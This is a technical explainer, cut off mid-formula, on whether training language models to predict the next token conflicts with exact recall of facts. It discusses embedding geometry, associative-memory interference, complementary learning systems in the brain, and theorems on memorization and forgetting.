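# Prediction training and exact fact recall in large language models

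## What prediction training rewards and what exact recall needs

A large language model is a computer program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build them mainly by training them to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The finished models also answer factual questions, often correctly, without consulting an encyclopedia. They learn the answers as they get better at prediction.

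Researchers disagree about how compatible prediction and exact recall are. Treating similar content alike helps a model predict text, because what it has learned about French cities in general helps it predict the next sentence about one. But to name the capital of France, the model has to distinguish Paris from Lyon, Marseille and every other place that appears in similar sentences.

### Predicting the next token

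A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or a fragment of one. The model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns the tokens so far into probabilities for the next. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and it consists of setting those weights by next-token prediction. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe the procedure. At each position in a training text the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then checks which token really came next and computes the cross-entropy loss:

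$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \hat{y}_t[w_{t+1}]$$

Here $T$ is the number of positions, $w_{t+1}$ is the token that follows position $t$, and $\hat{y}_t[w_{t+1}]$ is the probability the model gave it. The program adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, then moves on to more text. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is about 0.11 (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.3, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

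Averaged over a large body of text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token actually follows the preceding text. After "The capital of France is", writers often put "Paris", but they also put "a", "home" or "known". After "A large city in France is", they put "Paris", "Lyon" or "Marseille". A model that predicts perfectly reproduces all of these patterns, including the writers' mistakes, because the formula doesn't measure truth.

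Prediction training can still teach a model facts. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence saying that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, in which connecting the book with its writer lowers the loss on the last words. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) represents a fact as a subject and a relation that together lead to an answer, as France and capital lead to Paris. It sets aside relations with many answers, such as city, which for France leads to Paris, Toulouse and many others.

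Exact recall means giving the one correct answer to a factual question, rather than a similar or typical one. For example, Lyon correctly completes "A large city in France is" but not "The capital of France is". Generalisation means doing well on inputs the model never saw in training by using what they share with inputs it did see.

### The two pulls

Inside a model, everything is a list of numbers. An embedding is the list, or vector, by which the model represents a word, a name or a passage. The usual way to compare two of them is cosine similarity,

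$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

where the dot product $a \cdot b$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and $|a|$ is the length of $a$. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are orthogonal, at right angles. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work this out for vectors that simply count how often certain words occur near a given word in Wikipedia. With "pie", "data" and "computer" as the neighbours, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry". The principle is older than language models. Linguists in the 1950s had already noticed that words found in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings.

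Next-token training produces the same clustering of similar content without explicitly counting neighbours. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for models that predict accurately and whose learned vectors satisfy a condition that rules out degenerate cases. In these models, the distance between two tokens' embeddings tracks how differently their contexts are distributed. For example, Paris and Lyon both follow contexts such as "She took the train to", so their embeddings end up close together.

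The embeddings do not become identical, however. With no prediction error, two tokens share an embedding exactly when they occur in the same contexts with the same frequencies, and sentences about the capital of France are enough to make the embeddings differ. Wang's guarantee is weaker for rare tokens because the theorem's error term is $\sqrt{\epsilon/p}$, where $\epsilon$ is the prediction error and $p$ is the frequency of the rarer token. For the same $\epsilon$, the error term is ten times larger when that token is a hundred times rarer.

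The theorem concerns single tokens, but a fact ties a whole question to an answer, so the relevant vector is the internal state that the model computes from the entire prompt. The textbook's chapter *Transformers*, named for the network design behind most current language models, explains how the output layer uses this state. The layer scores each token $w$ by taking the dot product of the final state $h$ with a vector $e_w$, then converts the scores into probabilities. Identical states therefore yield identical probabilities. If both sentences about France left the model in the same state, it would assign too much probability to Lyon after one or too little after the other, and the loss would go up. The training objective pulls the two states together because the sentences share so much, but it also pushes them apart because their continuations differ.

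How far apart do they have to be? The way the output layer computes probabilities gives a simple answer:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{Paris})}{p(\text{Lyon})} = h\cdot(e_{\text{Paris}}-e_{\text{Lyon}})$$

Suppose Paris should be 900 times as likely as Lyon after the first sentence and 1.5 times as likely after the second. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 6.8 and 0.4, so the two states must differ by 6.4 along the direction $e_{\text{Paris}}-e_{\text{Lyon}}$ (assuming that vector has length 1). They can be identical in every other direction. Two states of length 30 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 9.5 apart, so they can meet this requirement if enough of their difference lies along that direction. A high cosine similarity between two prompts' states is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that a model will confuse their answers.

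*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) gives a similar formal result for a simplified model whose internal states can take any value. Contexts that allow the same set of next tokens end up with states pointing in the same direction, even if the proportions of those tokens differ. The shared part of each state grows without bound and dominates its direction, but a separate, finite part still encodes the exact proportions.

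The two pulls may also act at different times. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language of 800 inputs. Each input combined an arbitrary identifier, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of one of four shapes. The models had to produce one of eight labels, one for each pairing of colour and shape. The training signal did not mark "red circle" as any closer to "red square" than to "blue star", yet early in training the models' internal states clustered by shared colour and shape. With enough capacity and training time, this clustering faded and the states moved towards an arrangement in which all eight labels were equally far apart. The longest runs made 10,000 passes over the data, whereas a large language model sees most of its training text once or a few times, so the experiment does not show how far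 a large language model moves towards that arrangement for any particular fact.

### Memory as keys and values

The output layer is only the last step. Something earlier has to supply the information that the capital of France is Paris, and a common simplified picture of that step is the associative memory, a store that returns a value when it receives the matching key. The key $k_i$ is a vector that stands for the question (France, capital) and the value $v_i$ a vector that stands for the answer (Paris). All the pairs go into one matrix:

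$$M = \sum_{i} v_i k_i^{T}$$

Each term $v_i k_i^T$ is a grid of numbers that turns the key $k_i$ into a multiple of $v_i$, and the matrix is just the sum of these grids. To look up fact $j$, one multiplies the matrix by its key:

$$M k_j = v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_j) + \sum_{i\neq j} v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_j)$$

The first term is the signal, which is the value to be retrieved. The second is the interference, a sum of all the other values, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with the query. For keys of length 1, the overlap is the cosine similarity. If all the keys are orthogonal to each other, the interference is zero.

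Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, illustrate the problem with two statements, that Paris is the capital of France and that Lyon is a city in France, whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of about 0.7. If the matrix stores both facts with these embeddings as keys, a query for the capital returns Paris plus 0.7 of Lyon. A model that picks the value with the highest score still answers Paris, by a margin of 0.3 (the right answer's score minus that of the best wrong one). Adding a third fact, that a French city on the Rhône is Lyon, with a key that also overlaps 0.7 with the query, raises Lyon's score to 1.4, and the model gives the wrong capital.

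This picture is crude, because pretraining repeatedly adjusts weights across many layers to reduce errors rather than simply adding up pairs. A model also need not use as its key the embedding that makes two sentences about France look alike. Zahn and colleagues apply the formula, with clustered vectors as keys, to memories that a system writes while it is running. Nichani and colleagues apply the same construction to the weight matrices inside a transformer, but with random vectors as keys. Much of the disagreement over whether similar facts must interfere is about which kind of key is closer to what a pretrained model uses.

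### Three things that pass for recall

People say a model "remembers" something in at least three situations, and they can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

A model has memorized a passage verbatim if it can reproduce it word for word. Researchers usually test this by giving the model the opening of a training document and checking whether it produces the rest, token for token. A model can pass this test without being able to answer any questions about the passage.

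Recalling a fact is different, because the question may be phrased in any way. A model that has read in an encyclopedia that Paris is the capital of France should be able to answer a quiz question about it. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "non-verbatim memorization" to mean this ability to produce a factual association without reproducing the original text.

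Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, compared reciting with recalling by generating documents about invented events, which no model could have seen before, and mixing them into further training of existing models. The conditions that favoured one did not always favour the other. Terse, structured lists of the invented facts improved question answering least, while varied documents such as news articles and blog posts improved it more. Some of their results suggest that the models had partly learned the general character of the fiction instead of its individual facts, which makes the comparison slightly less clear than intended.

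Finally, a model may use a fact given in the prompt, which it can do by copying, without having stored the fact. *Transformers* describes a circuit called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, put this ability in conflict with recall from the weights. For instance, they told 31 models that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often, though model families differed widely. The wording of the question also had a large effect, shifting the share of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points in one model, Qwen3-14B.

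They also asked the questions without the false statement. Several of the smaller models did not name the right author for any of the books tested, so when they gave the false author from the prompt, they had no memory to override. Across six kinds of fact, accuracy without the false statement rose from 13% for the smallest model in the Pythia family to 53% for the largest.

The dispute over prediction and exact recall is about parametric memory, which is what a model can recall from its weights alone, without documents in the prompt or a search tool. Recitation and copying are relevant only where they could be mistaken for recall of a fact.

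### Two questions and four views

One question is whether getting better at predicting text makes a model worse at keeping similar facts apart, or whether minimizing the loss requires both. The other is whether pretraining achieves pattern separation in practice, a neuroscience term for turning similar inputs into clearly different internal codes before storing them.

There are four main views, and a researcher can hold more than one. Zahn and colleagues argue that prediction and exact recall are opposing goals, because the clustering that helps prediction also makes the keys of similar facts overlap. Others hold that good prediction requires storing facts, and the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* adds that memorizing an exception, such as the penguin among birds, can protect the general rule. A third group attributes factual errors to rare facts, which appear once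 or a few times in the training text, and to tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Finally, some researchers think that models store many of the facts they get wrong but fail to retrieve them, which are the "lost keys" in the title of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026).

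## The view that the two goals are opposed

The idea that a single memory cannot both generalise well and recall exactly came from research on the brain, before language models existed. The brain seems to use two memories instead of one.

### Why a brain might need two stores

In the 1950s a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes, from both sides of a patient's brain. Afterwards the patient, known as HM, could not form lasting memories of new events. HM had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but older memories and general intelligence seemed intact. Other patients show the same pattern, and in some severe cases the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more. New memories apparently depend on the hippocampus at first, and the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) only slowly takes them over.

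McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, asked why the brain doesn't store memories directly in the neocortex. Their answer, complementary learning systems theory, draws on the successes and failures of small artificial neural networks.

David Rumelhart had designed one of these networks to learn facts about living things. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", it had to produce the right completions, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". McClelland and colleagues trained it on the whole set of facts 500 times, changing the weights slightly after each fact. By the end, the network had similar internal codes for its two birds, the robin and the canary, and likewise for its two trees. It then learned a single fact about a new concept, that a sparrow is a bird. It gave the sparrow a code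 like those of the other two birds, and so correctly filled in what sparrows can do.

Learning a specific fact quickly can damage what such a network has already learned. McClelland and colleagues taught theirs that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they trained it on this fact alone, the network learned it quickly but came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin in with the old facts, the network learned more slowly, with almost no damage to its earlier learning.

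Networks do worse with arbitrary associations. In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on pairs of words such as locomotive and dishtowel, then on a second list that paired the same first words with different ones, such as locomotive and banana. People who do this task still recall more than half of the first list after mastering the second. The network lost nearly all of the first list before it got any of the second right. McCloskey and Cohen named this effect catastrophic interference.

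Several researchers reduced the damage by giving different items codes that overlap less. But Robert French observed in 1991 that less overlap also means less generalisation, because what a network learns about robins can affect what it predicts about sparrows only through weights that both use. It is hard to see how a network with just one set of codes could avoid this trade-off, which remains the best argument for the view that the two goals are opposed.

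According to the theory, the brain gets around this by keeping two sets of codes. The neocortex learns slowly and uses overlapping codes, while the hippocampus learns fast and performs pattern separation. O'Reilly and Norman describe part of the mechanism in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*. Only a small share of hippocampal neurons fire at any time, which reduces the overlap between codes. If 20% of neurons fire in each of two random codes, the codes share a fifth of their active neurons on average, but at 1% they share only a hundredth. The hippocampus later replays its memories, partly during sleep, so the neocortex receives each one many times, mixed with others, as the network did with the penguin.

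*What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) updated the theory. It gives the example of someone who meets a lion at a watering hole and needs to remember the place after a single visit. It also describes a drawback of separated codes, which is that they ignore what experiences have in common. But it makes the division between the hippocampus and the neocortex less strict. The hippocampus can support some generalisation by activating several related memories together, and the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it has already learned.

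The theory supports this view less than it first seems to when applied to language models. The slow store can hold specific facts, including exceptions. Rumelhart's network eventually learned that penguins cannot fly and retained the fact that robins can. McClelland and colleagues likewise expected that someone who often recalls what Neil Armstrong said on the Moon would eventually have the words in the neocortex. Pretraining also consists of small weight changes over thoroughly mixed text, the kind of learning that taught Rumelhart's network about penguins. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explicitly compares the weights to the cortex and treats the text in the prompt as the source of new episodes. On that reading, a language model already has something like two stores.

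McClelland and colleagues assume, however, that one or a few repetitions change the neocortex, the slow store, too little for it to recall an arbitrary combination of elements. The brain compensates through replay, but ordinary pretraining has no equivalent, so a fact that appears twice in the training text produces only two small updates to the model's weights. If the analogy holds, overlapping codes should cause the most trouble for rare facts and much less for common ones such as the capital of France.

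Recent work on giving language models a longer memory often uses the theory in a stronger form. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) calls the slow store "integrated but lossy". Its system compresses past conversations into a small set of extra weights and keeps a separate buffer for verbatim detail. *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs* (2026) also studies how to add episodes to a model whose pretrained weights stay fixed, and notes that the number of connections each episode needs limits how many can fit. Both works concern what a model learns after pretraining, and the limit they describe comes mainly from space, since a small store loses detail even when its contents have nothing in common.

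### From clustering to interference

Zahn and colleagues argue that current AI systems try to do everything with the neocortex. Their argument starts from the interference between overlapping keys in the memory matrix. They measure the overlap in a collection of facts by the average cosine similarity over all pairs of keys, which they call the semantic density, $\rho$. With $N$ facts in the matrix, the expected interference grows roughly as $N\rho$. They concede that this is approximate and that under some assumptions it may grow as $\sqrt{N}$ instead. The difference matters because $\sqrt{N}$ is only 100 for 10,000 facts.

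An obvious reply is that spaces with thousands of dimensions have plenty of room for vectors that barely overlap. Zahn and colleagues accept this and give a formula for the number that fit:

$$N \lesssim \exp\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2 d}{4}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is the largest cosine similarity allowed between any two vectors. With 7,000 dimensions and a limit of 0.1, there is room for about 40 million vectors. They argue that embeddings cannot use this room, because training must put similar sentences close together for knowledge about one to carry over to the other.

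They say pretraining won't find a way to achieve both goals, because it optimises for prediction and not for storage. They contrast the two as follows.

| | Prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Give the next token | Return one exact fact |
| Similar inputs | Should lead to similar outputs | Must remain distinguishable |
| Facts about France | Should cluster, so that knowledge transfers | Must be separable, so that lookup works |
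| What training rewards | Generalisation | Precision |

The row on similar inputs is the weakest because prediction training also teaches the model to distinguish similar inputs when their continuations differ, as with "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is".

The evidence for clustering has a related problem. Zahn and colleagues computed their text similarities with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model trained to place related sentences near each other, not to predict the next token. Its similarities therefore don't show which keys a large language model uses to look up a capital. Densities also vary more than Zahn and colleagues suggest. They put real-world knowledge at about 0.3 to 0.7, but the 16,309 facts they extracted from Wikipedia had a density of about 0.10.

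Finally, a memory can work with some interference, because the right value only has to score higher than the others. So pretraining may have separated the keys of similar facts well enough for recall, even if they still overlap.

### Four signs that pretraining has failed

Zahn and colleagues anticipate some of this doubt. They argue that if pretraining had made facts orthogonal, four familiar problems would not occur.

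Models often make poorer use of information in the middle of a long prompt than at its start or end, which is called the "lost in the middle" effect. The facts in this case are in the prompt, so the effect is weak evidence about how the weights store anything. Zahn and colleagues also did not find the effect in their own test. They moved a target fact to different places among 50 facts in a prompt, and the models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini) found it every time. Fifty facts at about 13 tokens each make a short prompt, so the test does not rule out the effect in long ones. But Zahn and colleagues conclude that the interference they describe is not a problem for attention over a small number of facts.

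They also cite an experiment in which their memory matrix collapses as more facts are added to it. They built the matrix by adding up the pairs themselves, with sentence embeddings as keys, and did not test facts stored by a pretrained language model. The collapse is therefore evidence about pretraining only if pretraining stores facts in the same way, which is the point in dispute.

Semantic drift, where an AI system on a long task gradually departs from what its earlier text meant, again has more to do with the prompt than with the weights. The paper's closest experiment tests whether models label facts consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the expected label 70% of the time. Its mismatches included writing "was_born_in" instead of "birth_place". The paper attributes the mismatches to habits of paraphrase rather than a failure of memory, since they happened even when the model could see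 its own earlier labels.

Of the four, only confusion between similar facts directly concerns parametric memory. Language models do name the wrong city or give one scientist's prize to another. Interference would produce such mistakes, but so would ignorance. A model that has never learned the capital of a small country, but has learned what capitals are like, will probably name another city in the region. To tell these causes apart, one would need to know whether the model had stored the right answer, or at least whether mistakes become more common as similar facts multiply while each fact's frequency stays the same.

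None of this contradicts the formal claim that Zahn and colleagues make, which covers only facts that a system writes into shared weights while running. They say that language models can store facts through slow pretraining, and they do not deny that larger models can memorise more. The same paper extends the claim to pretraining, with the table and the four signs, but gives no theorem or experiment for that extension. A weaker version could well be true, namely that training for prediction stores facts less reliably than training for storage would. Testing it would mean training the same network on the same text with each objective, and their experiments do not make this comparison.

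### An exact law for the trade-off

*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger argument, which does not depend on adding facts into a matrix. It works out how well any system can generalise and identify things if it compares them by similarity and can detect similarity only within a limited range.

Suppose a model sees two items and then a third, the probe. In the similarity task, a proxy for generalisation, the model must choose the item closer to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is a copy of one of the items, and the model must choose that one. In both tasks, it chooses each item with a probability proportional to the item's similarity to the probe. In the simplest version, similarity is 1 within a distance $\varepsilon$ and 0 beyond it, and the model guesses if both items are equally similar to the probe.

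Let $b$ be the probability that a randomly chosen item lies within $\varepsilon$ of the probe. In the similarity task, exactly one item lies within range with probability $2b(1-b)$, and then the model is certain to be right, since that item must be the closer one. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. In the identification task the matching item always lies within range, so the model has to guess only if the other one does too, which happens with probability $b$. The chances of success are therefore

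$$p_S = \tfrac{1}{2} + b - b^2, \qquad p_I = 1 - \tfrac{b}{2}$$

These formulas hold when items are equally crowded everywhere. Uneven crowding lowers $p_S$ by the variance of $b$. At $b = 0.1$, the model gets 59% of similarity questions and 95% of identification questions right. At $b = 0.5$, it gets 75% of both right. Widening the range up to that point improves generalisation but worsens identification, and widening it further worsens both.

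The cost of a wide range rises steeply with more items. When a model has to identify one of $n$, it chooses at random among all those within range, and its chance of success is

$$p_I^{(n)} = \frac{1-(1-b)^n}{nb}$$

For ten items, this is about 0.65 at $b = 0.1$ and 0.20 at $b = 0.5$, compared with 0.10 for pure guessing. For large $n$, it is close to $1/(nb)$.

The formula from Nurisso and colleagues concerns items that a model handles at the same moment, such as shapes in a picture, not facts stored in its weights. If it were applied to 10,000 stored facts with $b = 0.1$, exact recall would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. For recall to succeed half the time, $b$ would have to be about 0.00016, and the model's similarity judgments would then be no better than chance. Language models recall many thousands of facts and also generalise, so they cannot be using one all-or-nothing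 similarity for both.

One assumption that may not hold is finite resolution, which says that beyond some distance the model can no longer tell larger distances apart. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that this limit could come from noise, limited numerical precision, or network units that turn negative values into zero. Without it, the trade-off can disappear. If similarity falls off exponentially and the model can compute even the smallest values accurately, a steeper fall-off improves performance on both tasks, and $p_S$ and $p_I$ both approach 1.

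The simple version also assumes that a near neighbour scores as high as an exact match. If similarity instead falls linearly with distance, their formulas for items on a circle give 80% and 85% at $b = 0.5$, rather than 75% for both. Another assumption is that the model chooses items in proportion to their similarity. If it always chose the item with the highest score, it would identify every item perfectly as long as similarity peaked at the exact match, however broad the peak. Noise would cause errors, but accuracy would then depend on the amount of noise at least as much as on the amount of overlap.

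The experiments give the law some support in networks trained on the tasks it describes. One small network represented 50 items in 10 dimensions. When it was trained only to reproduce its input, it arranged the items as close to orthogonal as possible, and identification improved while similarity judgments did not. When it was trained to judge similarity, both improved until they reached a boundary close to the predicted one, after which one improved as the other got worse. In an image model for recognising birds, rewarding the model more for judging evolutionary relatedness generally made it worse at telling species apart, although one setting of the similarity threshold improved both.

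The test on language models is the most relevant here, and its results were rather different. Nurisso and colleagues gave three models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters prompts that listed up to 100 people and their years of birth. They tested identification by asking who was born in a given year, and similarity by asking who was born closest to a given year. All three models did well on identification, and their accuracy fell only slowly as the list grew, whereas the formula predicts a steep decline. They did worse on similarity, where accuracy never exceeded 0.7.

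One explanation is that a model can find a year in a prompt by matching its tokens, without using any approximate sense of which years are close. Two models that also process images did follow the predicted decline when they had to match colours among 4 to 12 squares. Unlike a fact, a shade of colour has no such exact label. Nurisso and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory leaves out representations built by combining simpler parts, and a question about the capital of France combines a country with a relation.

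### The no-escape theorem

*The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, March 2026) presents the most sweeping version of the view. It argues that any memory organised by meaning must eventually forget, and must sometimes recall things that it never stored. All five authors list the company Sentra as an affiliation, and they declare financial interests in another company, Dynamis Labs, whose repository hosts their code. These ties have no bearing on whether the proofs are right, but they are relevant to the paper's recommendations about what the industry should build.

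The theorem rests on five axioms. In plain words:

1. Retrieval depends on a single score, which rises with the dot product of a query vector and an item's vector.
2. Only meaning determines which items are relevant, so no other information can improve retrieval.
3. The system encodes items as well as it can for retrieval, within a limited budget of information.
4. Items fill the space around one another in a finite number of dimensions, so even a small neighbourhood of an item has some chance of containing others.
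5. An item that could cause false recall lies close to a weighted average of items the system has stored.

The result about forgetting follows from crowding. As new items arrive, some land in the neighbourhood of an old one and compete with it. If $\mu$ is the chance that a new item lands there and $\Lambda$ is the number of arrivals so far, the old item's retention is

$$R = e^{-\mu\Lambda}$$

If one arrival in 10,000 lands in an item's neighbourhood, retention falls to 37% after 10,000 arrivals and below 1% after 50,000. Retention here is the probability that no competitor has landed there, so the theorem in effect counts an item as lost once it has a single close competitor. A system that takes the highest score could still find the item if the query were accurate enough. Retention also falls to zero only if arrivals never stop, whereas pretraining repeats many facts and eventually ends.

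The result about false recall concerns a well-known psychology experiment in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and many later say that "sleep" was on it. Suppose a system represents words as vectors and accepts a word as studied if its score passes a threshold. The score of an average of vectors is the average of their scores, so if all the studied words pass by some margin, a word close enough to their average passes too. No threshold can then accept the whole list and reject "sleep".

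The proof is short and looks sound, but answering a factual question is a different task, because it depends on which answer scores highest rather than on which answers score high enough. An item that lies exactly at a weighted average of stored items can tie with the highest-scoring of them but never outscore it. A system may therefore be unable to avoid false recognition and still pick the right capital, as long as the right capital is the stored item with the highest score.

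Barman and colleagues are explicit about which systems their theorem leaves out. A system escapes if it keeps an exact record of what it stored or checks its answers with some separate symbolic procedure. It also escapes if it gives up retrieval by meaning, as keyword search does, or if the number of dimensions it uses for meaning grows without limit. They tested four remedies, mainly on an embedding model with 1,024 dimensions:

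- **More dimensions.** Padding the vectors with zeros up to 4,096 dimensions left the effective number of dimensions unchanged, and they report that forgetting continued as before. Their supplementary figures are puzzling on this point. The forgetting exponent, which is higher when memories fade faster, is 0.831 for the original vectors and 0.308 for the padded ones. Zeros cannot change any similarity between stored items, so the improvement presumably comes from the simulated noise in the queries, some of which ends up in the empty dimensions.
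- **Keyword search.** This eliminated forgetting and false recall, but it agreed with retrieval by meaning on only 15.5% of queries.
- **Orthogonalisation.** A standard procedure, Gram–Schmidt, put 500 vectors at right angles to each other. Interference fell to zero, and so did nearest-neighbour accuracy.
- **Compression.** Going from 50 clusters of memories to 2,500 reduced the forgetting exponent from 0.432 to 0.163, while accuracy fell from 98.8% to 92.8%.

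The orthogonalisation result is the most striking and illustrates French's old point about overlap well, but it was almost inevitable. Once all the vectors are at right angles, they are all equally near one another, so there are no nearest neighbours to find. The test rules out using one set of vectors both to find related items and to store items without interference. It leaves open the option of keeping overlapping vectors for finding related items and deriving separated ones from them for storage, which is roughly what the hippocampus does. The compression result is also milder than the theorem's name suggests, since a large reduction in forgetting lowered accuracy by only about six percentage points.

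### Does a language model recall by a single score?

Barman and colleagues include the weights of language models among the memories they discuss, so it matters a great deal whether recall from weights fits the axiom of a single score. A search over a database of embeddings fits it well, because the system compares the query with each stored vector and returns the closest. A transformer's output layer also takes dot products, but with possible next tokens, not with stored facts. By then the prompt has passed through many layers, each of which can amplify a small difference between two questions or discard a large similarity. A model can therefore recall a fact without computing a single dot product between the question and that fact.

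They anticipate part of this objection, that attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) is not cosine similarity. They reply that their argument only needs related items to lie closer together than unrelated ones, which they confirmed for all five memory systems they tested, using 143 pairs of sentences. The reply is inadequate because their proofs about forgetting and false recall also use the single score. They acknowledge that closeness alone does not make false recall unavoidable.

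Their behavioural tests do not answer the question for facts stored in weights either. When they gave a language model the word lists, it never marked a missing word as present, whereas an embedding database made this mistake for 58% of the lists. They explain, surely correctly, that the model could check the list in its prompt, so the test did not involve parametric memory. In another test, they put facts into the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B along with similar ones. Recall was nearly perfect with fewer than 100 similar facts and close to zero with more than 200. So similar facts can prevent a small model from recalling what is in its prompt, and recall drops much more abruptly than the forgetting formula suggests.

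For facts in the weights, their main evidence is that the same model answered fewer questions correctly on subjects with a larger number of similar sentences in Wikipedia. They counted those sentences with a separate embedding model, so the result is a correlation between the number of similar sentences and wrong answers. This correlation would be just as interesting if the theorem did not apply to language models.

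## The view that good prediction requires storing facts

The argument that prediction training doesn't conflict with exact fact recall starts from the training loss. Suppose a model has merged two facts, so that it gives the same probabilities after "The capital of Australia is" and "The capital of New Zealand is". If both sentences appear equally often and always end with the capital, its average loss is lowest when it gives Canberra and Wellington a probability of one half each. Its loss is then log 2, about 0.69, each time either sentence appears, compared with almost zero for a model that keeps the two facts separate.

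More generally, if the two facts appear $n_1$ and $n_2$ times, merging them adds this much to the total loss:

$$C = n_1\log\frac{n_1+n_2}{n_1} + n_2\log\frac{n_1+n_2}{n_2}$$

$C$ is above zero whenever both facts appear, however similar the two sentences are. So clustering reduces the loss only where the continuations agree.

This argument concerns the text a model trains on, and a model could lower its loss on that text by memorizing things that never come up again. Classical learning theory treated the ability to memorize arbitrary data as a warning sign for this reason. To show that good prediction requires storing facts, one has to show that memorizing single examples improves predictions on new data.

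### The long tail

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the first formal argument of this kind. The puzzle was that image classifiers fit nearly all their training labels, including wrong ones, even when they do much worse on new images. Feldman counts a label as memorized if the learner gets it right when the example is in the training set but probably wouldn't otherwise:

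$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

Capitals score high on this measure, since knowing the other capitals of the world helps little with the next one.

The argument treats data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution its long tail. A training set of $n$ examples will therefore contain exactly one example from many subpopulations. Some of these examples are flukes that will almost never recur. Others come from subpopulations with a frequency of around $1/n$, which are common enough to affect accuracy on new data. The learner can't tell from one example which kind it has.

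Suppose half of all questions are about 500 towns and the other half are about 50,000 villages. A learner sees 1,000 questions with their answers, and no answer helps it predict another.

| | Towns | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| Number of places | 500 | 50,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected number seen exactly once | 184 | 495 |
| Share of new questions about those places | 18.4% | 0.5% |

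A learner that discards every answer it has seen only once loses the answers to about 19% of new questions, apart from lucky guesses. Almost none of those questions are about villages, so ideally it would memorize only the towns. But it cannot tell the two apart, because it has seen each of the 679 places only once. Its best policy is to memorize all of them, although nearly three quarters are of almost no use.

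Feldman's theorem makes this general. In the version for singletons,

$$\text{error} \geq \text{optimal error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons the learner gets wrong}]$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of an item that has appeared exactly once. In the example above it is about $0.28/n$. Feldman also works out a more realistic case with 50,000 items and 50,000 samples, in which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. There $\tau_1$ is at least $0.47/n$ and about 17% of the samples are singletons. With ten possible labels, a learner that doesn't fit them does about 7 percentage points worse than the optimal error of 15%. If hardly any items have frequencies near $1/n$, the penalty almost vanishes, so the whole argument depends on the long tail.

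Some evidence comes from differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect a model. Feldman cites a comparison on photographs of house numbers in which private training reached 82.7% accuracy and ordinary training reached 92.8%. Private training also adds noise, which may explain part of the gap. Feldman and Zhang later removed the memorized examples from image training sets and found that accuracy on new images fell significantly. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

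### Storing details that turn out not to matter

Feldman's result is about labels, but Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks in which an accurate learner has to store nearly everything about many of its examples, including details irrelevant to the task (*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*).

In one task, each example is a string of $d$ bits. Every cluster fixes a few of the bits, and the rest are random. The learner sees a single example from a cluster and must later recognise another from the same cluster. Since one example doesn't reveal which bits are fixed, the learner has to keep them all. A second example would help a lot, because any bit that differs between the two can't be fixed.

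In another task, which is closer to language modelling, each source has its own random reference string. A training example consists of the source's name, the beginning of its string up to a random point, and the next bit as the label. Some bits are corrupted. New examples can stop anywhere, so the learner may need any bit it saw. With only one copy, it can't tell the corrupted bits from the true ones, so it ends up storing the errors too.

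For $n$ examples of $d$ bits each, Brown and colleagues prove that any learner close to the best possible accuracy must satisfy

$$I(X; M \mid P) = \Omega(nd)$$

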